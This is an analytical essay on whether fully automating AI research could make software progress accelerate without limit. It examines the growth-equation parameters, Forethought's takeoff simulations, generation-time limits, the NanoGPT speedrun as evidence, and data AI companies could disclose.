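These are good reasons to distrust a σ of 0.7 for AI research, but weaker reasons to expect a value near 1. AI researchers would have to try out new ways of working, and if those trials need chips, thinking faster would do little to shorten them. A σ of exactly 1 would remove the ceiling, but labour's limited weight would still reduce the return, so r would have to exceed 3 when computing's weight is two thirds.

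Davidson also estimates σ from the ceiling. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour could speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the limit is less than thirtyfold. With equal weights, a ceiling of about 30 corresponds to a σ of 0.83, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The median answer was sixfold. If that is right, the ceiling must be at least 6, and with equal weights σ must be at least 0.72.

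The argument depends on guesses about something nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. It also depends on the weights. If computing has a weight of two thirds, a thirtyfold ceiling requires a σ of about 0.89. Anyone who shares Davidson's intuition about the maximum speed should then estimate an even higher σ, but a sceptic could just as well keep σ at 0.83 and conclude that the ceiling is about eightfold.

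Davidson expects the exact value of σ within his preferred range to matter little until AI labour is many thousands of times the human contribution. He seems to underestimate its effect. In the table for equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If researchers could learn what they need from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips would allow many of them. Whitfill and Wu's second version already allows for this. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run, it effectively has a thousand times as many frontier experiments. Because this multiple is constant, it changes neither their estimate of σ nor the condition for acceleration. Labour can keep making up for missing chips only if researchers learn from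 ever smaller fractions of a full training run, such as a thousandth and then a ten-thousandth.

AI researchers can probably rely on small experiments only up to a point, because an invention like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute, can look unpromising in a small trial. They might learn to predict such effects from how results change across several small sizes, but they would still need some large experiments to check their predictions.

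Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen considerably. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, but it did not.

If σ is zero and the number of frontier experiments stays constant, research input F can't grow, and rising difficulty steadily reduces the growth rate of software. Under the growth equation, a starting rate of 0.99 log points a year would fall after nine years to about 0.27 with β at 0.3, or about 0.13 with β at 0.72. Measurements of software progress show no comparable slowdown.

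This makes a σ of zero hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out some dependence on large experiments. Gains from using the same inventions in ever larger training runs could have hidden part of the slowdown.

### Do cheaper experiments solve the problem?

Davidson argues that the sceptical case fails because better software makes experiments cheaper, so neither input to research stays fixed. If labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A, F does too, whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. More generally, suppose the number of experiments grows as A^ε and labour grows as A^θ. When σ is below 1, the slower of the two sets the pace in the long run, and the condition becomes

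min(θ, ε) · r > 1

With θ at 1 and r at 1.39, ε would have to be above about 0.72. We can't assume that it is. Most experiments involve training models, whereas AI labour involves running them, and an improvement to one doesn't necessarily help the other.

Counting the past fall in the cost of experiments also lowers r, to between 0.55 and 0.76 on OpenAI's figures. At those values, growth would fade even if both inputs kept pace with software.

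Whitfill and Wu also object that efficiency gains reduce the computing power needed for frontier training as well as for experiments. Suppose a company uses 300 units of computing power for its main training run and 100 for experiments, which is enough for a third of a full-size experiment. Its software then becomes twice as efficient. Last year's model now takes only 150 units to train, so 100 units are enough for two thirds of that run. But the company will probably use the better software to train a more capable model with the same 300 units. A full-size experiment for the new model still takes 300 units, so the company still has enough for only a third of one.

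The company could avoid this constraint by keeping its models at the same level of ability. Each training run would then need less computing than the last, so the company could run more full-size experiments. AI labour would become cheaper and more plentiful, though not more capable. The company might later use this much larger workforce to build more capable models, but it would then need frontier-scale experiments again. The outcome depends on how well results from the less capable models carry over to better ones, and the same uncertainty applies to small experiments.

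Davidson's last reply is that AI research can progress in several ways, such as through better-designed experiments or better training data, and only one of them needs to avoid being limited by computing. This is a fair criticism of a formula with a single σ. However, improvements from a method that needs few chips may also run out sooner, and self-sustaining acceleration requires many successive doublings. Davidson very tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress will raise effective training computing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

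### What if AI improves hardware too?

The analysis so far holds hardware fixed. Ord points out that some of the earliest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and later by Hans Moravec, instead had AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models software and hardware progress together. In this model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Better chips support more AI researchers and more experiments, and those researchers can design better chips.

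Growth then accelerates if all the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome rising difficulty. No single sector has to manage this alone. A stripped-down version, which leaves out the model's economic feedback, shows how much easier this makes acceleration. Let r_H be the returns to research effort for hardware, and suppose labour is the only input to research in both sectors. AI labour grows in proportion to the software level times the hardware level. The condition is then

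r + r_H > 1

instead of r > 1. Software with an r of 0.7 would fade on fixed chips but accelerate if r_H were above 0.3.

Now suppose software research also needs experiments and σ is below 1. On fixed chips, no positive value of β allows permanent acceleration. If hardware improves, the number of experiments grows with it. In the long run, software grows r times as fast as hardware, so AI labour, which benefits from both, grows 1 + r times as fast as hardware. Hardware in turn grows r_H times as fast as the labour that improves it. The loop strengthens itself if

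r_H · (1 + r) > 1

If r is 0.86, r_H only has to exceed 0.54. Davidson's earlier estimates of r_H, about 5 to 7, would satisfy the condition even if software stopped improving. They may well be too high for AI labour alone, since chip research also needs laboratories, specialised machines and physical tests. Spending on all of these was growing while hardware improved in the past, so the estimates have the same bias as those for software.

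In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and his co-authors fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI systems take over further tasks fast enough.

The six-year figure leaves open whether physical production could keep up. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop (the generation time) rapidly approaches zero. A loop that runs through hardware includes making chips and installing them in data centres. If AI systems can't keep shortening those steps, progress could still accelerate for a while but could not follow the simulated path to the end.

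## Would the parameters stay the same as progress speeds up?

The growth equation treats λ, β and θ as constants, which can't be right forever. No program will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist, so software efficiency has a ceiling. At the ceiling, growth is zero however many researchers there are, which no constant β can produce. Well before then, β would have to rise as easy improvements run out, and r = λ/β would fall.

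Researchers also fitted the exponents to data from much slower growth, in fields where software doubled every few months to two years. Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, applies them to software that initially doubles about every 11 days.

### The initial jump

The simulation begins when AI systems take over all AI research at one company. Computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. Software progress first speeds up by some factor, and then the feedback loop speeds it up further or slows it down.

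Forethought estimates how much progress would speed up if each researcher were replaced with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers, asked directly, guessed that this would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Since software and computing each account for about half of progress, Davidson and Houlden convert this to a factor of 10 for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a factor of 28. Interviews about working with a tenth of the computing gave a factor of 21, and the growth equation gives 15.

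The simulation nevertheless uses a range of only 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Earlier AI systems will probably have sped up research already and made some of the easy improvements, so full automation should add less than these estimates suggest. It is sensible to lower the range for this reason, but how far to lower it is a judgement.

### How far away is the ceiling?

Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a halfway point. They assume that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 times.

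They then guess how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be:

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Extending the differences between more and less able people | 3- to 10-fold |
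| A better basic learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about a 7,000-fold improvement, and multiplying the high ones gives nearly 10^14. Davidson and Houlden consider the high figure extreme and suspect some double counting, so they cut it to 10^10. When the gap between AI and human learning is included, software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. They count each factor of ten as a year of AI progress at the recent pace, which puts the ceiling 6 to 16 years of progress away. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates about 10^13, which falls within this range but comes from the same organisation.

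These gains are improvements in what a fixed amount of computing can achieve, whereas the historical studies mostly measure reductions in the computing needed for a fixed result. The ceiling on those reductions could be much lower, since training a capable system presumably requires some minimum amount of computing. Epoch AI has found hundredfold gains at fixed ability but no confirmed examples of much larger ones. Davidson first treated this as a reason to doubt a very high ceiling, but in the Forethought discussion he accepted that it is weak evidence about how much more a fixed amount of computing could achieve.

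### A worked example of falling returns

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is D doublings away, then after n doublings

r = r₀ · (1 − n/D)

where r₀ is the starting value. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates until r drops below 1. This happens after D·(1 − 1/r₀) doublings. With the median r₀ of 1.2, acceleration ends after only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling.

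The table uses the simulation's median inputs. The recent doubling time is 3 months, the initial jump is eightfold, and the exponent on parallel labour is 0.3.

| Doublings to the ceiling | Doublings before r falls to 1 | Peak pace compared with the pace just after the jump | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 9% faster | 19 |
| 44 | 7 | 16% faster | 26 |
| 64 | 11 | 24% faster | 31 |
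| 88 | 15 | 33% faster | 35 |
| no ceiling | r stays at 1.2 | no peak | infinitely many, after 11 months |

Raising the ceiling from 24 to 88 doublings adds 16 doublings to the first year, so software ends the year about 65,000 times as good as it would with the lower ceiling, but the peak pace barely changes. With median inputs, the feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down too soon.

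It is not entirely clear which row represents Forethought's central case. A footnote converts each year of AI progress into 4 doublings, which puts the ceiling at 24 to 64 doublings. But if software doubles every three months and accounts for half of all progress, a year of overall progress equals 8 software doublings. Ten years of progress would then require 80, and some of the published runs reach ten years, which they could not do with a ceiling of 64. The footnote refers to doublings of effective training compute, and Davidson and Houlden elsewhere count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. The intended ceiling is therefore probably 48 to 128 software doublings, with a median of 88.

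The straight-line decline is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say returns could worsen much earlier, for example if later improvements need enormous experiments. They say returns could also hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. This assumption matters most for the extreme outcomes. A commenter who reran the simulation with r constant until software hit the ceiling found that the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from about 20% to 33%. With no ceiling, it was about 60%.

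### What the simulation predicts

Forethought ran the model many times with inputs, including the starting r, drawn at random from their ranges.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round these results to one digit, so the one-year chances become about 60% and 20%. A year of progress here means a year of hardware and software progress combined. Since hardware stays fixed, making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

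In a version of the model where AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. This version also starts with a higher r (a median of 1.7) and a more distant ceiling, since software is less advanced at the start. Davidson says the gradual version would be slower than the original if the parameters were left unchanged.

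In the online discussion of the Forethought paper, some readers objected that the analysis was far more detailed than the knowledge behind it. One asked why a better basic learning algorithm should give a 3- to 30-fold improvement instead of 300-fold or 3 million-fold, and found no argument in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers. The same reader worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

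Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing it down lets others see and change its assumptions. He pointed to the paper's repeated warnings about its numbers and removed the word "exactly" from its description of the forecast. He agreed that the estimate for the learning algorithm was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulation's range. But he maintained that the analysis contains real evidence, such as the estimated gap between AI and human learning and the chance that r is already below 1.

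Davidson's defence of the method is convincing, but it doesn't make his probabilities for extreme outcomes reliable. After another reader noticed that the high guesses multiply to about 10^14, not the 10^12 originally stated, Davidson raised the simulation's upper limit on gains beyond the brain from 10^10 to 10^16 and reran it. The chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years within four months went from almost zero to about 10%.

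The 60% figure therefore depends mainly on r and the initial jump, while the 20% figure depends heavily on a ceiling that nobody knows how to estimate. Forethought's claim that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change in how AI works also depends on this ceiling. Thirty years of progress would require a 10^30-fold gain, which the assumed ceiling rules out.

### The time for one trip round the loop

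Even without a ceiling, software could not follow the growth equation to infinity. The equation assumes that every improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. But they have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

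Let A_n be the software level after n rounds of self-improvement, and let T_n be the time the nth round takes. If every round takes three months, there are only four in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the additions are. For example, if A starts at 2 and each round squares it, A rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite after any number of years.

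Infinite growth by a fixed date requires infinitely many trips before that date, so the trips must shorten quickly enough for their total time to be finite. If the first trip takes 3 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months. If the trips instead take 3 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and A stays finite at every date.

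Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The sum of all the times T_n is finite.
2. The sum of all the gains in A is infinite.

If the first condition fails, larger gains can't make up for it. The second condition is easier to meet. A small, constant gain on each trip is enough, and so are shrinking gains if their sum has no limit.

| Time per trip | Gain in A per trip | Growth of A |
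|---|---|---|
| Constant | Same amount | Linear |
| Constant | Same percentage | Exponential |
| Constant | Rising percentage, without limit | Faster than exponential, finite at every date |
| Halves each time | Same amount | Infinite at a finite date |

A shrinking doubling time is not enough to make A infinite at a finite date, because a loop of fixed length can contain more and more doublings. For example, if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A is then finite at every date, even though its growth looks explosive.

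Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If they stop shrinking and each trip around the loop keeps improving A by the same percentage, progress would go through four phases. It would grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortened the loop, then grow exponentially at a much higher rate set by machines, and finally slow down near the ceiling. The condition θ·r > 1 could describe the second phase well but be a poor guide to the third.

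No measurement at today's software level can show whether growth would become infinite, since that depends on how gains and generation times behave at all higher levels. Ord also stresses that slower forms of growth can be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have to adapt to a decade of progress every year.

### Training runs and faster updates

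The generation time depends on the kind of improvement. Ord puts it at decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for better pre-training, and seconds for changes to a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so if a training run takes three months, the third doubling is already shorter than a run. The calculation also assumes that the AI workforce improves continuously. If new models instead take over every three months, each incorporating everything discovered before it starts work, a tenfold speed-up takes about 27 months rather than 17. Even 27 months is an underestimate, because a model usually can't incorporate discoveries made during its own training run.

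A company could use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. In another variant of its simulation, Forethought assumes that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software. Under this assumption, the chance of three years of progress within one year stays about the same, and the chance of ten years rises from 17% to 19%. The rule also lets training runs lengthen when progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

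Applying the rule to Chan and colleagues' figures raises the number of doublings needed for a tenfold speed-up from 8.5 to 12, and the time from 17 to 23 months. Three-month training runs would have to shrink to about nine days. That may be possible, but continued acceleration would require even shorter runs. Each step of training depends on the one before, so runs probably have some minimum length.

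The difficulty arises immediately in Forethought's central case, where software doubles every 11 days after the initial jump, or about eight times during a single three-month training run. Davidson and Houlden say that their estimate of the jump already allows for training time, and the retraining variant only adds the effect of further changes in pace. That variant does not show how a company would train the first models quickly enough.

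The delay matters less here than one might expect, because the jump accounts for most of the growth. With the same median inputs, no ceiling, and new models taking over every three months, software doubles about 26 times in the first year. With continuous updating and no ceiling, it would become infinite after 11 months. With continuous updating and a ceiling 44 doublings away, it also doubles about 26 times in the first year. A three-month loop can therefore limit growth in the first year as much as a fairly low ceiling.

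The feedback loop could continue between pre-training runs through improvements that don't need a new run. AI researchers could rewrite the code that runs the model, improve its scaffold, or give it some additional training. More efficient code would add AI labour as soon as it worked.

Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might make some progress, but the model's ability would limit it. Short loops would then give a burst of progress after each new model, while the speed of progress over longer periods would still depend on how long the next model takes to train. But if additional training can keep adding new abilities, the relevant generation time could be weeks instead of months.

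## Which experiments and disclosures would narrow the ranges?

Some of the unknown numbers matter much more than others. Tadepalli ranks the six inputs to his model by Sobol index, which is the share of the variance in the outcome (explosion or no explosion) that would disappear on average if researchers learned one input's exact value and stayed as uncertain as before about the rest.

| Input learned exactly | Share of uncertainty removed |
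|---|---|
| Growth of inference efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research labour | 11% |
| Tail index of task lengths | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | under 1% |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, together | 24% |

The 31% not covered by the 45% and the 24% depends on combinations of parameters. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 log points a year is enough for an explosion if research labour grows at 0.8 but not if it grows at 1.0. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Even someone who knew the efficiency rate exactly would on average be about as uncertain as a person who is 84% sure whether an explosion would occur.

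The ranking depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. His 40% error for efficiency growth is a weighted average of the errors in his four sources. One source, the 0.09 estimate, reports no error, so he uses the error from one of the others. The average leaves out how much the sources disagree with each other. Including that disagreement would raise the error to about 100%, almost entirely because of the 0.09 estimate, and efficiency would matter even more. The tail index might also matter more if its range extended down to the 0.34 that the GDPval data imply. The ranking can't cover computing for experiments because the model leaves it out.

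### How precise would the measurement have to be?

Tadepalli's central efficiency return is 1.07. Distinguishing it from 1 with 95% confidence requires a standard error of at most ln(1.07)/1.96, or about 3.5%. The current error in the efficiency rate alone is more than eleven times as large. If that error came only from having too few observations, researchers would need about 130 times as many to reduce it to 3.5%.

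An error of 3.5% is small enough to distinguish an efficiency doubling time of 9.0 months from one of 8.4 or 9.7. A laboratory that measured its software level twice, two years apart, would need each measurement to be accurate to within about 4.5%. More data of the same kind won't achieve this accuracy, because much of the error comes from choices such as which models to include.

The growth of research labour is uncertain by about 17%, so the return would be far too uncertain even if the efficiency rate were known perfectly. The two rates also cover different periods. Tadepalli's efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff counts start in late 2022.

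How much precision is enough depends on the true return:

| True efficiency return | Largest standard error that still separates it from 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or 2.0 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 1.07 | 3.5% |
| 1.2 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 21% |

A measurement with a total error of 15% could distinguish the return from the threshold of 1 if the return were above about 1.34 or below about 0.75, as it is in roughly half of Tadepalli's draws. So a much better measurement could settle whether the efficiency condition holds, even if an error of 3.5% is out of reach. If the true return is very close to 1, no realistic measurement will settle the question, but any acceleration or fading would then be slow.

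### Experiments that isolate one parameter

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They propose experiments on data, computing budgets and scale.

The data experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. In a simple version, researchers would train models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data. Suppose new algorithms alone cut the computing needed 3-fold, new data alone cuts it 4-fold, and both together cut it 10-fold. The algorithms are then worth 3-fold with the old data but only 2.5-fold with the new, so the share of progress credited to each depends partly on which change is counted first. The result affects r, because AI researchers on fixed chips may not be able to improve data as fast as companies have so far. Cunningham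 and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time gain, whereas AI systems could help make post-training data. The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues varied the algorithms but not the data, so they cover only half of these combinations.

Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring how much computing limits research by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they innovate. This would provide evidence on σ between labour and computing that doesn't rely on how companies respond to prices. But important discoveries are rare, so a trial would need many teams, and ideas could spread from one team to another. A short trial would also make computing look more essential than it is if teams need months to adapt to a smaller budget. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed an experiment of this kind among the data they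 would like, and called it expensive.

The scaling experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. This would show how far small experiments can make up for a shortage of chips. Gundlach and colleagues have done this for a few designs, but only with models of up to 29 million parameters. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the test at the scale of a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments alone would settle the debate.

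As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If the managers are right, their answers can be used to calculate λ and σ, which can't be determined from growth rates alone. Doubling both inputs multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so an answer of 1.6 implies a λ of 0.68. σ is below 1 if the product of the answers for researchers and computing is less than the answer for both. With answers of 1.2 for researchers and 1.3 for computing, the product is 1.56, which is less than 1.6, and σ is about 0.76. If managers had said 1.25 instead of 1.2 for researchers, the product would be 1.63 and σ about 1.24. No manager can guess that precisely, so the survey would be more useful for estimating λ than σ.

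### A trial with fixed computing and varying labour

AI agents make it possible to run a randomised trial without hiring hundreds of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option only briefly, but a workable trial isn't hard to design.

One experiment would give teams of agents the same training program and the same number of chip-hours for experiments, but give some teams 16 times as much AI labour, run on separate chips. Researchers would measure how much each team reduces the computing needed to train a model to a fixed quality. If 16 times the labour produces 4 times the log reduction, the exponent on labour with fixed computing is ln 4/ln 16, or 0.5. Giving other teams the same labour but more chip-hours would show how much computing matters.

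The same trial could estimate β if some teams started with an older version of the program. Suppose the newer version is 8 times as efficient as the older one, and equal teams improve it half as much. Then β is ln 2/ln 8, or about 0.33.

The trial needs far fewer teams when the groups differ greatly in labour. If the gains of identical teams typically vary by 50%, estimating the exponent with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 26 teams per group with a 16-fold difference in labour, but over 400 with a 2-fold difference.

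Afterwards, the researchers would retrain models with each team's improvements at 10 and 100 times the original scale, which the agents never had access to. This matters because teams with more labour might find more tricks that work only on the small model. If they improve the small model 4 times as much but the larger models only twice as much, the useful exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.5. One weakness is that the agents' training data may describe later improvements, which would make old programs look easier to improve than they were. Copies of one AI system may also produce less varied ideas than a group of people, so the exponent might not apply to human researchers.

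### The contest to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, already provides part of this trial. Contributors to a shared program called modded-nanogpt compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Because the hardware and the target stay the same, halving the time means doubling the software level for this one task. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors cut the record from 45 minutes to 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds.

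| Date | Record time | Growth since the previous row, log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | – |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 4.1 |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | about 0 |
| October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 0.4 |

The slowdown looks like evidence of a high β. Growth averaged 4.1 log points a year until January 2025 and 0.6 over the next 17 months. The typical software level was about 6 times as high in the later period. If research effort was constant, β is about 1.1. If effort quadrupled and λ is 0.5, β is about 1.5.

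By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records, but nobody recorded the hours they worked or the ideas that failed. The early pace also owes a lot to research done elsewhere. By a rough classification of the 77 records, ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and new ideas only 1.6 times. Progress in the first months therefore mostly reflects how quickly people could copy known methods into a simple program, which makes β look too high. If the series starts in July 2025 instead, the pace shows no clear decline. Without a record of effort, the series doesn't give a usable estimate of β.

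A similar contest for models that make predictions from tables of data has an even larger total gain. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that the time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, or 81-fold. The total gain depends heavily on how inefficient the first program was, so it isn't a sound way to compare the two contests.

Four of the speedrun records up to March 2026 list an AI system alongside a human contributor. Wang (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Recursive then cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort on a separate track, where the aim is to reach the target in fewer training steps by changing the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model during training) and a few related settings. Over two weeks, two coding agents did about 10,000 runs using about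 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result took 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

That is a gain of only 2%, but nobody knows how much work it would have taken people, so it doesn't show that the agents were unproductive. The gain also comes from a single level of effort, so it can't be used to estimate λ. Repeating the exercise with several amounts of AI labour would be much more informative. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) has ready-made starting points for such a test. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the previous record's program, with or without hints, and has to reproduce the next improvement. Estimating β would require letting the agents look for any improvement, with equal effort at each starting point.

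The main doubt is whether gains from the contest matter for large models. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* notes that the contest misses effects that depend on scale and rewards tricks that exploit its rules. Some gains do carry over. For example, Muon, an optimizer that a contributor invented for the contest, was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The contest also helps answer a question raised by Cunningham and colleagues: why did past inventions help large training runs most? Perhaps better algorithms only work with more computing, in which case AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually get stuck. Or perhaps researchers looked for algorithms that suit large runs because budgets were growing. Contestants looked for gains at a fixed small scale, and training became 35 times as fast in about two years. This somewhat favours the second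 explanation, though many of the ideas came from research on larger models.

### What AI companies could disclose

Companies could supply much of the missing data from records they already keep. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and assesses the feasibility and commercial sensitivity of each. Five bear directly on the growth parameters and overlap with the list from Cunningham and colleagues.

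| Measure | What it would help to estimate | Public so far | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for a fixed score, by model generation | growth of A | outside estimates of 3- to 10-fold a year | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Number and seniority of researchers | growth of E | total staff, growing 2- to 3-fold a year | moderate to high | moderate to high |
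| Division of computing between training, experiments and AI labour | weights of the inputs, θ | rough outside estimates for training and experiments | moderate to high | high |
| Computing's share of research spending | weight of computing | outside estimates for a few companies | high | moderate |
| Staff reports of uplift | θ | occasional surveys with different questions | high | low |

Efficiency should come first, given Tadepalli's ranking. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to report it for both training and running models. A company could measure the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability by giving each new model the same research tasks. Measuring training efficiency may require training models that the company doesn't otherwise need. Outside researchers find it hard to estimate training efficiency themselves because in 2024 many leading companies stopped publishing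 how much computing they used for pre-training, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

Even the split of computing between experiments and training is unclear. Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used a third as much computing as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since the Epoch estimate counts any training run that didn't directly produce a released model as an experiment.

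No company publishes AI labour's share of its research spending, and this figure could change recent estimates of r. If the share rose from 0.1% to 10% during the six months in which the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding models grew 100-fold, research effort would have grown by about 1.33 log points a year instead of 1.15. With software growing by 1.27 log points a year, r would fall from 1.10 to about 0.95. If AI labour reached only 1% of spending, r would barely change.

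In surveys of uplift, asking the same question every time matters more than getting the level right. If staff always report 1.5 times their true multiplier, a true rise from 1.3 to 2 appears as a rise from 1.95 to 3. Both are increases of 0.43 log points, so the estimate of θ is unaffected. Surveys may still miss some gains, because people stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI does it. A randomised trial could avoid this by assigning researchers to an older or a newer model. Unlike METR's trials, it wouldn't ask anyone to work without AI. If both models were trained with the same amount of compute, the difference in output would come from software alone.

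Some of this reporting has begun. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what the two leading companies have published. Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, AI's role in development, human oversight of its agents and the resources they use. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the pace of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often those agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said what values of these measures would lead it to limit automation.

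Anthropic could also release more of the data it has already collected. Tadepalli notes that the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but published only the totals. In those totals, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If only people can do the rest, the human-only share shrank at about 0.58 log points a year. With that rate and his other inputs unchanged, Tadepalli's formula gives an automation return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45.

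The 0.8 is probably too low, because Claude may be able to do many tasks that it doesn't yet lead, and the pace of automating the first tasks may be a poor guide to the later pace. But the size of the gap suggests how much the detailed ratings could add, because they would let researchers measure the automated share directly instead of inferring it from 15 long test tasks.

Companies may not want to reveal their budgets to competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals, and that independent organisations check the data. The growth equation needs only growth rates and shares, so a company could also set its 2024 software level, staff and computing to 100 and publish only how each has changed since.
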